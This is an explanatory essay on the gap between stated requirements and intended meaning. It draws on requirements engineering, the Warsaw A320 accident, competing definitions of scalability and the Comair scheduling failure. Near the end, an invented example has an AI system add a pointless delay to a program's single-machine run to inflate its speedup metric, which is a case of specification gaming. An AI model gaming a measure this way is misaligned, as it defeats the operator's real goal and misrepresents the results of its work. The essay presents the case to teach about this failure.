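# Stated Requirements and Intended Meaning: Specifying What an AI System Should Optimise For

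## How can a system meet its requirements and still fail its operators?

The *operator* of an AI system is the person or organisation that deploys it and must state what it should do. The statement may be a sentence in a chat window, a page of company rules or a formula that scores the system's output, and it nearly always leaves out part of what the operator has in mind. The system then acts on one reading of the statement. The *intent gap* is the difference between what a person means and what the resulting system does.

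This problem is older than AI. Software engineers know it from requirements engineering, the work of finding out what customers need and writing it down precisely enough to build from. Everyday words cause much of the trouble. Customers ask for software that is "fast" or "scalable", and engineers have never agreed on one definition of scalability. Some software failures are programming errors, but Jackson (1997) pointed out in *The meaning of requirements* that a program can run on a working computer, satisfy its written description, and still cause a disaster because the description was wrong or relied on mistaken assumptions about the world.

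### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

Many courses now teach a model that Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) begins by separating the machine, which is the computer and the software to be written for it, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will feel the machine's effects.

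A *requirement* is a condition that the operator wants to hold in the world. A *specification* is a description of how the machine itself should behave, written so that the requirement will be met. It may mention only events that the machine and the world share, such as a signal on a wire. It may constrain only what the machine controls, and it may not depend on the future. A *domain assumption* is a belief about the world that links the two, and it has to hold whatever the machine does. Jackson writes the relation between them as

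E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the domain assumptions (he calls them environment assertions), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the world. If the argument needs a fact, somebody has to write that fact into E. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, add a check that is easy to forget: E and S must not contradict each other, since anything at all follows from a contradiction.

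Jackson and Zave's example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants anybody who has paid to be able to enter. The rule against free entry can be written as Enter ≤ Coin, meaning that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. A programmer can't implement this rule directly, because the turnstile signals the computer when a visitor inserts a coin and when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position, but not when the visitor steps through. The computer also can't make anyone pay, since it controls only a lock.

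Facts about the turnstile close the distance. A visitor has to push before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one is through, so entries never exceed pushes. It is therefore enough to keep pushes from exceeding coins:

Enter ≤ Push ≤ Coin

A locked barrier does not move, so the computer must lock it once the pushes have used up the coins, before another visitor can push. Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry, and at least 10 more before the next push, so the computer has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. For visitors who have paid, it must release the lock within 250 milliseconds. The finished specification mentions coins, pushes, lock signals and times, but no longer mentions entries, which are what the zoo cares about.

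Software can meet its specification and still fail its operators if an assumption behind the specification stops being true. If the damper wears and visitors start getting through in half a second, software that locks the barrier after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but the next visitor can get in without paying before the barrier locks.

Not everyone distinguishes requirements from specifications as Jackson and Zave do. Easterbrook (2004) notes in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, that other authors and the IEEE's standard on the subject treat the requirements as whatever the specification document contains. On that usage, a system that conforms to the document has met its requirements by definition, so the zoo has no grounds for complaint. On Jackson and Zave's usage, the zoo can complain that the turnstile meets its specification but fails to satisfy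 the requirement.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 on its way from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. The accident has become a standard teaching example for the model, and Easterbrook, who credits the example to Jackson, gives the fullest classroom version. Reverse thrust redirects engine exhaust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, and it is especially dangerous in the air. So:

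- Requirement: reverse thrust is available only when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- Specification: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors send pulses.
- Domain assumption: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- Domain assumption: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Together, the specification and the two assumptions imply the requirement. At Warsaw, according to this account, the aircraft touched down very lightly on a wet runway and reverse thrust would not engage. The software met its specification exactly, but the second assumption was false, and the pilots had no way to stop.

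Easterbrook's requirement uses "only when", while Atlee and colleagues use "if and only if". The difference matters because an aircraft whose reversers never open would satisfy "only when". The aircraft at Warsaw met that condition but failed the other half of "if and only if", that reverse thrust should be available *whenever* the aircraft is moving on the runway. The zoo's customers also wanted both halves of their requirement, and Jackson and Zave wrote both down.

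The real braking logic was different. Ladkin (1995), in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, worked through the passages of the flight crew's manual that describe it. For the reversers to open, the manual required a reverse signal from the engine controls, another from the pilots' thrust levers, and a signal that the main landing gear had compressed. Wheel pulses do not appear. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) agrees on that point and gives a separate condition for each of the three devices that slow the aircraft:

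| Device | Effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | Turn engine exhaust forwards | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Ground spoilers | Destroy the lift of the wings, so that weight settles on the wheels | Shock absorbers compressed on both main gears, *or* wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Wheel brakes (normal mode) | Slow the wheels | Wheel speed on both main gears above 80% of a computed reference speed |

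Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, so the designers' assumption was closer to "a landed aircraft presses down on both legs" than to "a landed aircraft has turning wheels".

That assumption was false for nine seconds. The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and they added speed, as their airline's manual allowed. They came down through 50 feet at about 159 knots, against a reference speed of 130, with a strong tailwind. They banked to counter what they took to be a crosswind, and the right main gear touched down alone, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, and four seconds after touchdown the crew had the reverser levers at full, but neither had any effect. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only after the left gear registered contact, at 1,525 metres, and the wheel brakes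 began to work about four seconds later.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated that at 152 knots the wings were still carrying about 51.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight. That left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, barely enough to compress one leg. He estimated that even with the wings level, the sequence would have started about four seconds late. Spoilers are meant to reduce lift and put weight on the wheels, but here the lift was keeping off the weight that would have released them.

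Wheel speed could also release the spoilers, but the tyres were worn and carried so little weight that the wheels slid on the standing water and did not spin up. According to Leyman, wheel speed together with one main wheel on the ground could release the reversers too. The manual and the commission both contradict him, and they are the better evidence. On their account, the classroom story is right about the wheels but wrong about the reversers, which would have stayed shut however fast the wheels had turned.

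The simplification does not affect the logical point, since a specification combined with a false assumption still fails to meet the requirement. But it hides a detail of some use to designers of such conditions. The spoilers had two seemingly independent ways of detecting a landing, and excessive speed contributed to the failure of both.

The accident had causes other than the software. The commission attributed it to the crew's decisions and actions, and wrote that the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual had affected those actions. Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres from the start of the runway to stop, and had 2,830 available. If braking had begun as soon as one main wheel and the nose wheel were down, as on the Airbus A330 and A340, the aircraft would have needed 2,745 metres. Keeping within the 20 knots of extra speed that the airline permitted would have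 reduced the distance to 2,700. Either change alone would have kept the aircraft on the runway by a small margin, and he thought it pointless to single out one cause.

### Four sources of the gap

The intent gap has four sources, three of which make instructions unclear. Jackson observed that ordinary terms such as "sale" mean different things to different speakers, that even an agreed term has hard cases, and that any general statement about the world may have unlimited exceptions. The fourth source is mistaken beliefs about the world.

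A phrase is *ambiguous* if it has two or more distinct readings. Ladkin found a consequential example in the A320 manual. One condition for the spoilers to retract is that a lever "is pushed down", which may describe the lever's position or the act of pushing it. If the lever is already down and the spoilers are still up, the aircraft has a fault on the first reading, but on the second the pilot may only need to work the lever again.

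A term is *vague* when there is no clear boundary between what satisfies it and what does not. Jackson's list of things that people call requirements includes "The operator interface must be easy to learn", which has one obvious meaning but no obvious threshold. This is a *quality requirement*, a requirement about how well a system works rather than which functions it has. Jackson was inclined to leave it out of his model, which he built for functions and for precise limits such as response times.

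Omission, or *underspecification*, means leaving out something that matters to the operator, so that several behaviours fit the instruction. If the zoo had asked only that nobody enter without paying, a turnstile that never unlocks would have met the requirement.

A precise and complete instruction can still fail if it relies on a *false domain assumption*. The designers of the aircraft used for Flight 2904 expected it to have weight on both landing gear legs when it was on the runway, but on that flight it did not.

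Real failures do not always fit a single category. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson blamed the lack of an explicit definition of "shut", which makes this a problem of unclear terms. One could equally blame the false assumption that the valve always responded to the current.

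The distinction still matters in practice, because the usual kind of testing catches none of the four. Easterbrook separates *verification*, which checks the program against its specification and the specification against the stated requirement, from *validation*, which checks that the stated requirements and domain assumptions are the right ones. Verification can in principle be objective and even automatic, but validation depends on judgement about the world, and two competent people may disagree. To address one part of the problem, Ladkin proposed listing a separate variable for the sensed version of every condition in the world that the logic depends on. In a shorter paper, *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, he described Warsaw in those terms, as a case in which the sensors did not detect that the plane was on the runway. Listing "landed" and "sensed as landed" separately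 at least prompts an engineer to ask when they might differ.

### From software to AI

With ordinary software, one person works out the specification and another can read it. This is less true of AI systems, and how much less depends on how the operator's wishes reach the system.

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to what a system does. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, adjusts the system so that behaviour with high numbers becomes more frequent. The reward function is a numerical specification, and it shares the turnstile's limitation because it can use only what a computer can measure. A developer who wants helpful answers might reward answers that users rate highly, on the domain assumption that users give high ratings to answers that help them and to no others. The rating is then a *proxy*, a measurable quantity optimised in place of what the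 operator wants. *Specification gaming* occurs when a system satisfies such a measure while defeating its purpose.

A *prompt* is the text someone gives a trained model to get something from it. Typical prompts look more like requirements than specifications. "Write a summary that the board can follow" states a condition on the world, that particular people understand a document. Nobody has worked out from it how long the summary should be, which terms need explaining or what the board already knows. The model's answer settles these questions, and the operator may see only the answer. Jackson and Zave carried out their derivation line by line, but the model leaves no such derivation for anyone to check, or at best a partial one if it also writes out its reasoning.

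An *agent* is an AI system that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as running programs, searching for information or editing files, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Its specification consists of the prompt, the tools it can use, the permissions on those tools and any rule about when to stop or ask. If an operator tells an agent to free up disk space and lets it delete anything, the permission does more than the instruction to determine what gets deleted. Long tasks also depend on many small, unwritten assumptions about the domain, such as that one folder is a spare copy or that an account is only for testing.

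Whether a system works also depends on its setting. Easterbrook imagines password software that works in an office but fails in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them. The program is the same, but the domain assumption that users keep their passwords secret no longer holds. A general-purpose AI model is used in far more settings than its developers can examine in advance.

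Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of this danger in a 1960 article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He wrote that if a machine acts so fast or so irrevocably that people cannot step in before the action is complete, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, which makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt. The owner's instruction is an example of omission, as described above.

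Wiener's condition about stepping in deserves as much attention as his remark about purposes, because a wrong specification does less damage when somebody can overrule it. The Main Commission found that the A320's crew had no means of overriding the lock on the spoilers and reversers, and recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency mode in which the usual conditions would not apply.

In 2018, *Building safe artificial intelligence*, an essay by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team, described this problem in systems that learn by distinguishing three specifications. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description of a system that does exactly what its operator wishes, and is hard to put into words. The *design specification* is what developers use to build the system, such as a reward function. The *revealed specification* is the description that best fits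 what the system does, which an observer has to infer from its behaviour.

The design specification corresponds closely to Jackson and Zave's S, and the ideal specification corresponds roughly to their R, though it describes a system and R describes the world. The main addition is the revealed specification. Jackson and Zave assumed a programmer would write code to fit S, and left the fit between code and S to ordinary software engineering. Nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line, so it can depart from the design specification even when that specification is sound. A developer may therefore have chosen the wrong reward, or chosen a good one and ended up with a system that learned something else.

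The DeepMind scheme has no separate category for domain assumptions, and flight 2904 shows the danger of leaving them out. The braking logic behaved as designed, so the design and revealed specifications matched. On most landings they also matched the ideal specification. An engineer comparing the three on a dry runway at normal speed would have found nothing wrong. To find the fault, the engineer would have had to ask what the design assumed about weight, water and speed.

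## What does it mean to call a system scalable?

"The system must be scalable" is a quality requirement, like the demand for an easily learned interface on Jackson's list. Most people would agree that a scalable system copes well with growth, but they may disagree about what will grow, what counts as coping well, or how much the owner should have to spend. Computer scientists have proposed formulas and classifications to settle these questions, but their definitions conflict, so a system can be scalable under one definition but not another.

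### Hill's challenge

By 1990 "scalable" was a common selling point for multiprocessors, computers in which many processors share the work. That year the computer scientist Mark Hill, in *What is Scalability?*, tried to give the word a rigorous meaning. He started from two standard measures. Let time(n, x) be the time that a system with n processors takes to solve a problem of size x, where size is the amount of memory it takes to write down the input. *Speedup* is the time a job takes on one processor divided by its time on n processors, and *efficiency* is speedup divided by the number of processors:

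speedup(n, x) = time(1, x) / time(n, x)

efficiency(n, x) = speedup(n, x) / n

If a job takes 100 seconds on one processor and 20 seconds on ten, the speedup is 5 and the efficiency is 0.5, so half of the processing power is wasted. An efficiency of 1 means that ten processors finish in a tenth of the time. That is normally the best possible result, although memory effects occasionally push efficiency a little higher.

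Under Hill's strict definition, a system is scalable if its efficiency is 1 for all algorithms, all numbers of processors and all problem sizes. No system meets this definition, partly because many algorithms contain steps that must run one after another, which leaves the other processors idle. Even an algorithm without such steps has too little work to share among ever more processors if the problem stays the same size. A thousand processors, for example, cannot usefully divide up the sorting of 500 numbers. Letting the problem grow with the machine avoids this, but researchers disagreed about how fast it should grow.

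Hill saw a deeper fault in the definition, which was that it tested algorithms as much as systems. An algorithm that is hard to divide up runs inefficiently on every machine, so its poor result tells a buyer little about any one of them. To cancel out the algorithm, Hill tried comparing the real machine with an imaginary one that runs the same algorithm on the same number of processors. If time*(n, x) is the imaginary machine's time, then

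efficiency*(n, x) = time*(n, x) / time(n, x)

His candidate was the parallel random access machine, or PRAM, a mathematical model in which all processors work in lockstep and each can reach any part of a shared memory in a single step. No real machine can keep up with that. Real processors take up space, and signals cannot travel faster than light, so communication across the machine slows down with at least the cube root of its size. Each component can also connect directly to only a few others, which adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of n. Hill allowed for both limits in a second definition, under which a system is scalable if

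efficiency*(n, x) = O(1 / (n^(1/3) log n))

For 1,000 processors, the cube root is 10 and the logarithm (to base 2) is about 10. Constant factors aside, such a machine could run at a hundredth of the PRAM's speed and still count as scalable. Strictly, the O sets a ceiling on efficiency, not a floor, so anyone who applied Hill's definition literally would count even the slowest machines as scalable. Hill must have meant a floor, and a computer scientist would probably read it that way.

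The PRAM is also a family of machines, whose versions differ in whether several processors may read or write the same memory location at once, and in which value is kept if they write different ones. On some problems, one version takes longer than another by a factor of log n. At best, then, an engineer could call a system scalable relative to one specified version of the PRAM, and only after checking every algorithm. Hill considered this too much work for people who build computers.

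Hill also doubted that builders should care whether a system is scalable. Thinking about enormous systems had given researchers good ideas. The designers of the NYU Ultracomputer invented a way to combine simultaneous requests for the same word of memory, and their ideas later influenced commercial machines. But the best design for an unlimited number of processors need not be the best for ten. Ten may run best on a bus, a simple shared connection that does not suit large systems. Hill advised a company whose first model would have four processors to think ahead to 80, but probably to build that first model with a bus anyway. Without a rigorous definition, he wrote, calling a system scalable is "about as useful as calling it 'modern'". He challenged his colleagues to define the word or stop using it to describe systems.

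People were still using the word "scalable" four years later, when Sun and Rover (1994), in *Scalability of Parallel Algorithm-Machine Combinations*, found no adequate definition in common use. They defined scalability more narrowly, as Hill had suggested, for a particular algorithm on a particular machine, and measured it for two algorithms on two parallel computers. This makes scalability measurable, but a buyer who asks whether a computer is scalable gets a separate answer for each algorithm.

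### The same job sooner, or a bigger job in the same time

The dispute over how fast a problem should grow began with an argument by the computer designer Gene Amdahl. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), he defended building better single processors instead of combining many. Part of any job has to run serially, one step after another, and more processors do nothing to shorten that part. If s is the serial share of the job's time on one processor, then

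speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a simulation takes 100 seconds on one processor, and 5 of those seconds are spent on serial work. With 100 processors, the other 95 seconds of work take 0.95 seconds, so the whole job takes 5.95 seconds. The speedup is 100/5.95, or about 16.8, and the efficiency is only 0.17. Even with infinitely many processors, the job would take 5 seconds, so the speedup cannot exceed 20.

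Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that seemed to contradict this pessimism. On a machine with 1,024 processors, he and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had achieved speedups of 1,021 for a simulation of stress in a beam, 1,020 for waves on a surface and 1,016 for unstable fluid flow. Gustafson argued that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. People who get a bigger machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. He found that serial work, such as loading the program, does not grow with the problem.

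The 100-second simulation comes out very differently on this view. Its owner gets 100 processors and enlarges the problem until the run takes 100 seconds again. The serial part still takes 5 seconds. In the other 95, the 100 processors do 9,500 seconds' worth of work, so a single processor would need 9,505 seconds for the enlarged problem. The speedup is 95.05. Gustafson's formula, which he credits to his colleague E. Barsis, gives the same result:

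scaled speedup = n + (1 − n)s′ = 100 − 99 × 0.05 = 95.05

Here s′ is the serial share of the time on the *parallel* machine.

| | Problem size fixed | Running time fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one processor | 100 seconds | 9,505 seconds |
| Time on 100 processors | 5.95 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Speedup | 16.8 | 95.05 |
| Efficiency | 0.17 | 0.95 |

The program and the machine are the same in both columns, and both results are correct. Shi (1996) showed in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two formulas are mathematically equivalent once "serial share" means the same thing in both. In the enlarged problem, the serial part takes 5 seconds out of 9,505 on one processor, or about 0.05%. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives 95.05.

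Gustafson had overlooked the difference. He gave the serial share of his three programs as 0.4 to 0.8%. For those shares, Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of only about 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, so he asked how results above 1,000 were possible. According to Shi, Gustafson's percentages were shares of the time on the parallel machine. As shares of the time on one processor, they are 0.0004 to 0.0008%, and with those values Amdahl's formula predicts almost exactly the speedups Sandia measured.

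The remaining disagreement is about the users. A bank that has to process today's payments has a job of fixed size and wants it done sooner. A weather service with an hour to produce a forecast may prefer to use the full hour to produce a more detailed one. Gustafson's claim that problems grow to fill the machine is a domain assumption in Jackson and Zave's sense, which held for the scientists at Sandia but would not hold for the bank.

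Extra work may also achieve less than it seems to. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a technical report from the same month as Gustafson's article, warns against confusing the amount of work with the size of the problem, because in many scientific problems the work grows faster than the size. In a three-dimensional simulation, for example, doubling the resolution in every direction and halving the time step takes 16 times the work. At that rate, a hundred times the work makes the grid only about 3.2 times as fine.

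Engineers now call the fixed-size test *strong scaling* and the growing-problem test *weak scaling*, terms that an IEEE overview of scalability also uses. A supplier who promises only "scalability" has not committed to passing either test. Asking for a high speedup is no safer, because speedup is measured against the run on one processor and also rises if that run gets slower.

### Coping as it stands, or room to extend

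Most people who ask for scalable software today are thinking of a service with many users, and not of one long calculation. Weinstock and Goodenough (2006), in *On System Scalability*, studied how engineers use the word for such systems. They worked at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Department of Defense sponsors, and they had noticed that many systems failed early because of problems that appeared only under heavy use. They reviewed nearly 20 papers, interviewed people with experience of large systems, and found two main meanings:

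- Scalability is the ability to handle more work without added resources.
- Scalability is the ability to handle more work by repeatedly applying a cost-effective strategy for adding capacity.

When people call a system scalable in everyday speech, they often mean that it will cope with more work *as it stands*. Four of the papers used the word this way. One called a simulation language scalable because a model with 500,000 objects ran in nine seconds on a personal computer. Scalability *by extending the system* was much more common in the literature, though Weinstock and Goodenough often had to read closely to see that an author meant it.

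Sorting illustrates the difference between a program that is scalable as it stands and one that is scalable by extension. A simple sorting method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n² for n items, while a better one takes about n log n. For a million items, that is a trillion steps compared with about 20 million. A program that switches to the better method can handle far more work on the same computer, so it becomes more scalable as it stands. But the owner can make this improvement only once. If the program also cannot use a second processor, the owner cannot keep adding capacity, and the program is not scalable by extension.

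In the opposite case, an online shop runs on one small server that can handle 1,000 customers at a time, and each additional server is cheap and adds nearly the same capacity. As it stands, the shop fails when it has more than 1,000 customers at once, but it is scalable by extension.

Weinstock and Goodenough measured extension with an efficiency of their own. If D₁ is the workload that one processor can handle with acceptable response times, and Dᵢ is the capacity that the i-th processor adds, then

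Eₙ = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / (n × D₁)

In their illustration, two processors have 1.9 times the capacity of one, so E₂ is 0.95. This measure resembles Hill's efficiency and has the same name, but Hill's compares how long one job takes, while this one compares how much demand a system can handle. The two can give different results. In the same illustration, the two-processor system responds more slowly than the one-processor system when there is little to do, because its processors have to coordinate. Designers sometimes accept slower responses in order to serve more people later, so a customer who asks for software that is "fast and scalable" may be asking for two things that conflict.

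Whether an upgrade is "cost-effective" depends on the owner's budget. Weinstock and Goodenough describe a system that slows down as demand rises. Its administrators fix the problem twice by adding a memory chip. The third time, they have to replace the motherboard, and after that no affordable remedy is left. The system is scalable up to that point for an owner who can pay for all these upgrades, but not scalable at all for one who spent everything on the initial purchase. Weinstock and Goodenough tried to express cost-effectiveness as a function of cost and efficiency, but they did not specify the function and wrote that the subject needed much more work.

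They thought it unreasonable to call a system scalable without giving at least one measure of demand and one of response, each with a permitted range. One of their examples is a website that handles 10,000 simultaneous users with delays of no more than a second. Even then, a change that helps the system handle one kind of demand can make it handle another worse, for instance if administrators give the web server memory that the database was using.

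The international standard for software quality does not settle what "scalable" means. Scalability was added to its list of qualities only in the second edition (ISO/IEC, 2023). According to the summary in *ISO 25010*, a web page named after the standard, a product is scalable to the extent that it can handle a rising or falling workload, or that its capacity can be adjusted to suit. This definition covers both of the meanings that Weinstock and Goodenough separated. The standard also lists *capacity* as a separate quality, defined as meeting requirements for maximum limits such as the number of simultaneous users, which overlaps with handling the workload without adjustment. A January 2026 draft of the companion standard on measurement (ISO/IEC, 2026) gives no target values, because these depend on the product and its users' needs.

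### Comair, December 2004

Comair was a regional airline based in Cincinnati and owned by Delta Air Lines. It assigned its 1,800 pilots and 1,000 flight attendants to flights with a program called TRACK. It had used the program, which it leased from SBS International, since 1986. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of December 2004 Holiday Air Travel Disruptions* (2005) reconstructs what happened at Comair.

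On 22 December a severe winter storm hit Cincinnati. Over three days Comair cancelled or delayed 3,100 of its 3,400 flights, and its staff entered about 6,200 changes to crew schedules. At about 10 p.m. on 24 December, just as the airline was starting to recover, TRACK shut down. Its code contained a limit of 32,000 transactions a month, and Comair had reached it. Managers at Comair and SBS said they had not known about the limit. From January to November, Comair had averaged about 25,800 transactions a month and had never gone above 30,000.

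The airline had a backup procedure on paper, which had rescued seven flights during a power cut that January. It could not support a normal day's schedule, so Comair cancelled all 1,100 flights on Christmas Day. Technicians got TRACK running again late that evening by restoring its data from 21 December and adding only the flights that had flown since, which brought the count back down to about 25,800. By then crews and aircraft were in the wrong places. From 25 to 28 December Comair cancelled or delayed 3,900 of its 4,500 flights.

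Weinstock and Goodenough count this as a failure to cope as it stands. They point out that there was probably no warning, because the program worked normally until it stopped rather than gradually slowing down. An engineer who judged its scalability by response times would have seen nothing wrong on the afternoon of 24 December.

It is harder to judge whether TRACK was scalable by extension. Comair's temporary fix was to put pilots and flight attendants into separate subsystems, each with its own limit of 32,000. This quickly doubled the capacity, which was enough until a new system, in testing since June, could take over. But it was a poor strategy for repeated growth, because Comair had no third group of crew to split off.

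The limit had also worked as an unwritten domain assumption that no month would bring more than 32,000 transactions, and that assumption held for 18 years. If Comair had asked SBS in November 2004 whether TRACK was scalable, SBS could have said yes in good faith. It would have been more useful to ask how many schedule changes the program could take in one month, but somebody at Comair would first have had to realise that a storm could multiply changes while the airline stayed the same size. SBS told the investigators that none of the seven other airlines using similar systems was in danger of reaching the limit, because they had fewer flights.

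### Several kinds of growth and several criteria

One response to such cases is to divide the word into types. André Bondi did this in *Characteristics of Scalability and Their Impact on Performance* (2000), where he distinguished four:

- *Load scalability*: the system works without undue delay or wasted effort under light, moderate and heavy traffic.
- *Space scalability*: its need for memory does not grow to intolerable levels as the number of items it handles increases.
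- *Space-time scalability*: it continues to work smoothly when the number of items increases by orders of magnitude. A search method that is quick on a short list but very slow on a long one fails this test even if the list fits easily in memory.
- *Structural scalability*: nothing in its design or in the standards it follows blocks growth in the number of items, at least within a chosen period.

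Bondi's example of poor load scalability was early Ethernet, in which computers shared one cable. When two computers transmitted at once, their messages collided and both had to try again, so under heavy traffic the network lost much of its capacity to collisions. His example for structural scalability was telephone numbers. A numbering plan with a fixed number of digits works until the numbers run out, however good the exchanges are.

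On this scheme, Comair's problem was structural. TRACK may have had excellent load scalability, but a faster computer would not have helped, because the limit was a number in the code. The types help with such diagnoses, but their definitions use terms like "undue" and "intolerable", which have no clear boundary. Structural scalability also depends on a period that somebody has to choose. TRACK was structurally scalable over the ten years from 1986, but not over 20.

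Duboc, Rosenblum and Wicks (2007), in *A framework for characterization and analysis of software system scalability*, complained that scalability was so poorly defined that claims about it were hard to evaluate or to compare across sources. They treated it as a relation between two sets of variables. An analyst chooses which features of the system and its surroundings will vary, such as the number of users or processors, and which qualities to watch, such as response time or cost, then examines how the qualities depend on the features. They treated this as a *multi-criteria optimisation problem*, a search for the best choice when there are several goals that may conflict. They applied the framework to a real system and used it to compare the scalability of alternative designs.

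At ten times today's traffic, one design for fraud-detection software might check each payment within a second but cost ten million dollars a year to run, while another might take an hour and cost two million. A bank that wants to stop fraudulent payments before the money leaves will call the faster design scalable. A bank that only has to report suspicious payments at the end of the month will prefer the cheaper one. Both banks have the same measurements, but they rank the designs differently because they give different weights to speed and cost.

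This makes disagreements about scalability easier to locate, but it gives no guidance on which variables to choose or how to weigh them. In a follow-up a year later, Duboc, Letier and Rosenblum called this a key weakness of the framework, because its numerical analysis rested on arbitrarily defined variables and functions, which could compromise the results. Working with a large system for detecting financial fraud, they tried to reduce the risk by first establishing the goals of the people involved. The framework is still the most complete answer to Hill's challenge among those described here. It requires the operator to specify everything that the word "scalable" leaves out, so it can accommodate both Gustafson's fixed running time and Weinstock and Goodenough's budgets.

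### How organisations write the requirement

In practice, operators often don't supply it. *Agile Scalability Requirements* (Brataas and Fægri, 2017) examined three Norwegian organisations: EVRY, which supplied software to banks and other customers; Powel, which served the energy and construction sectors; and Altinn, the country's largest public web portal. The study drew on staff interviews, observation of performance reviews and project documents. All three organisations knew a great deal about scalability, but were paying for expensive re-engineering because their projects had not dealt with it in time.

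One requirement they found was "our solutions shall scale vertically and horizontally". Engineers scale a system vertically by giving it a more powerful machine, and horizontally by giving it more machines. The requirement therefore names two ways of adding capacity, but not how many users to expect, how much data each will send, how quickly the service should respond or how much the extra machines may cost. It is also very hard to violate, since almost any system runs somewhat better on a better machine.

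Brataas and Fægri noticed that vague requirements rarely need revising, so people forget about them. It was often unclear who was responsible for them. Testers need numbers to run a test, so they sometimes had to guess and propose their own requirements, by which time the architects and developers might already have moved on to other projects. The guess then became the working definition of "scalable", even though the tester probably did not know what the customer needed.

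Ignorance of the researchers' concepts does not seem to explain this, since several interviewees found them valuable and even obvious, yet the organisations did not use them. The researchers blamed the lack of a systematic way to apply the concepts, and speculated that unclear responsibility was the fundamental cause. The evidence is thin. The paper is a short early report that gives no figures for how often these problems occurred, and it presents vague requirements as only one possible cause of the expensive rework. But it does show that experienced engineers can know the right questions and still leave them unanswered, so that someone else has to answer them later.

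The main readings leave the operator with different questions:

| What "scalable" may mean | Question for the operator |
|---|---|
| More processors finish the same job sooner (Amdahl) | How soon do you need the result? |
| More processors finish a bigger job in the same time (Gustafson) | Would a bigger job be of any use to you? |
| The system handles more work as it stands (Weinstock and Goodenough) | How much more work, and how slow is too slow? |
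| The owner can keep adding capacity at a reasonable cost (Weinstock and Goodenough) | How often will you need to expand, and what can you afford? |
| Nothing in the design blocks growth (Bondi's structural scalability) | Which numbers could grow, and over how many years? |
| Chosen qualities stay acceptable as chosen features vary (Duboc and colleagues) | Which qualities matter to you, and which would you give up first? |

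## What happens when a system optimises one measure of a vague goal?

Operators who cannot agree on what "scalable" means may settle for a number such as speedup, which is precise, easy to measure and often high for well-built parallel software. But a slow one-machine run also raises speedup, so an *optimiser*, any process that searches for the option with the best score, may choose a slow program.

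### Two programs

In this invented example, a company owns 16 identical machines and wants its nightly sales report as early as possible. Two programs can produce it:

| | Time on 1 machine | Time on 16 machines | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| Program B | 320 seconds | 25 seconds | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Program B with an added delay | 400 seconds | 25 seconds | 16 | 1 |

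The company asks an AI system for the more scalable program and, to make the request precise, tells it to maximise speedup on 16 machines. The system picks B, even though A finishes ten seconds earlier on 16 machines. Even on a single machine, A would produce the company's report five seconds sooner than B does on all 16.

Suppose the system may also edit the code. It can add a pointless delay to B that occurs only when the program runs on one machine, making that run take 400 seconds. The speedup rises to 16 and the efficiency to a perfect 1, but the report still takes 25 seconds.

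B's high speedup is still useful information. If both programs follow Amdahl's formula, A contains about 14.7 seconds of serial work and B about 5.3, so B would finish sooner than A on 34 or more machines. A company planning to buy a hundred machines might sensibly choose B. This company has 16 and wants an early report, but it never told the system that it wanted the report early.

### Systems that lost to a laptop

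McSherry, Isard and Murray examined a similar case in published research on processing very large data sets in *Scalability! But at what COST?* (2015). They collected the running times other researchers had reported for systems that spread work over many processor cores. Then they wrote simple programs for the same tasks that used a single thread, which is one sequence of instructions on one core, and ran them on a high-end 2014 laptop.

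One task was PageRank, which scores each node of a network by the links that lead to it. Another was to find connected components, the groups of nodes that links join together. These are the times in seconds for a Twitter network with 42 million nodes and 1.5 billion links:

| System | Cores | PageRank (20 rounds) | Connected components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,784 |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 | 200 |
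| GraphX | 128 | 419 | 251 |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 242 |
| Simple single-threaded program | 1 | 300 | 153 |
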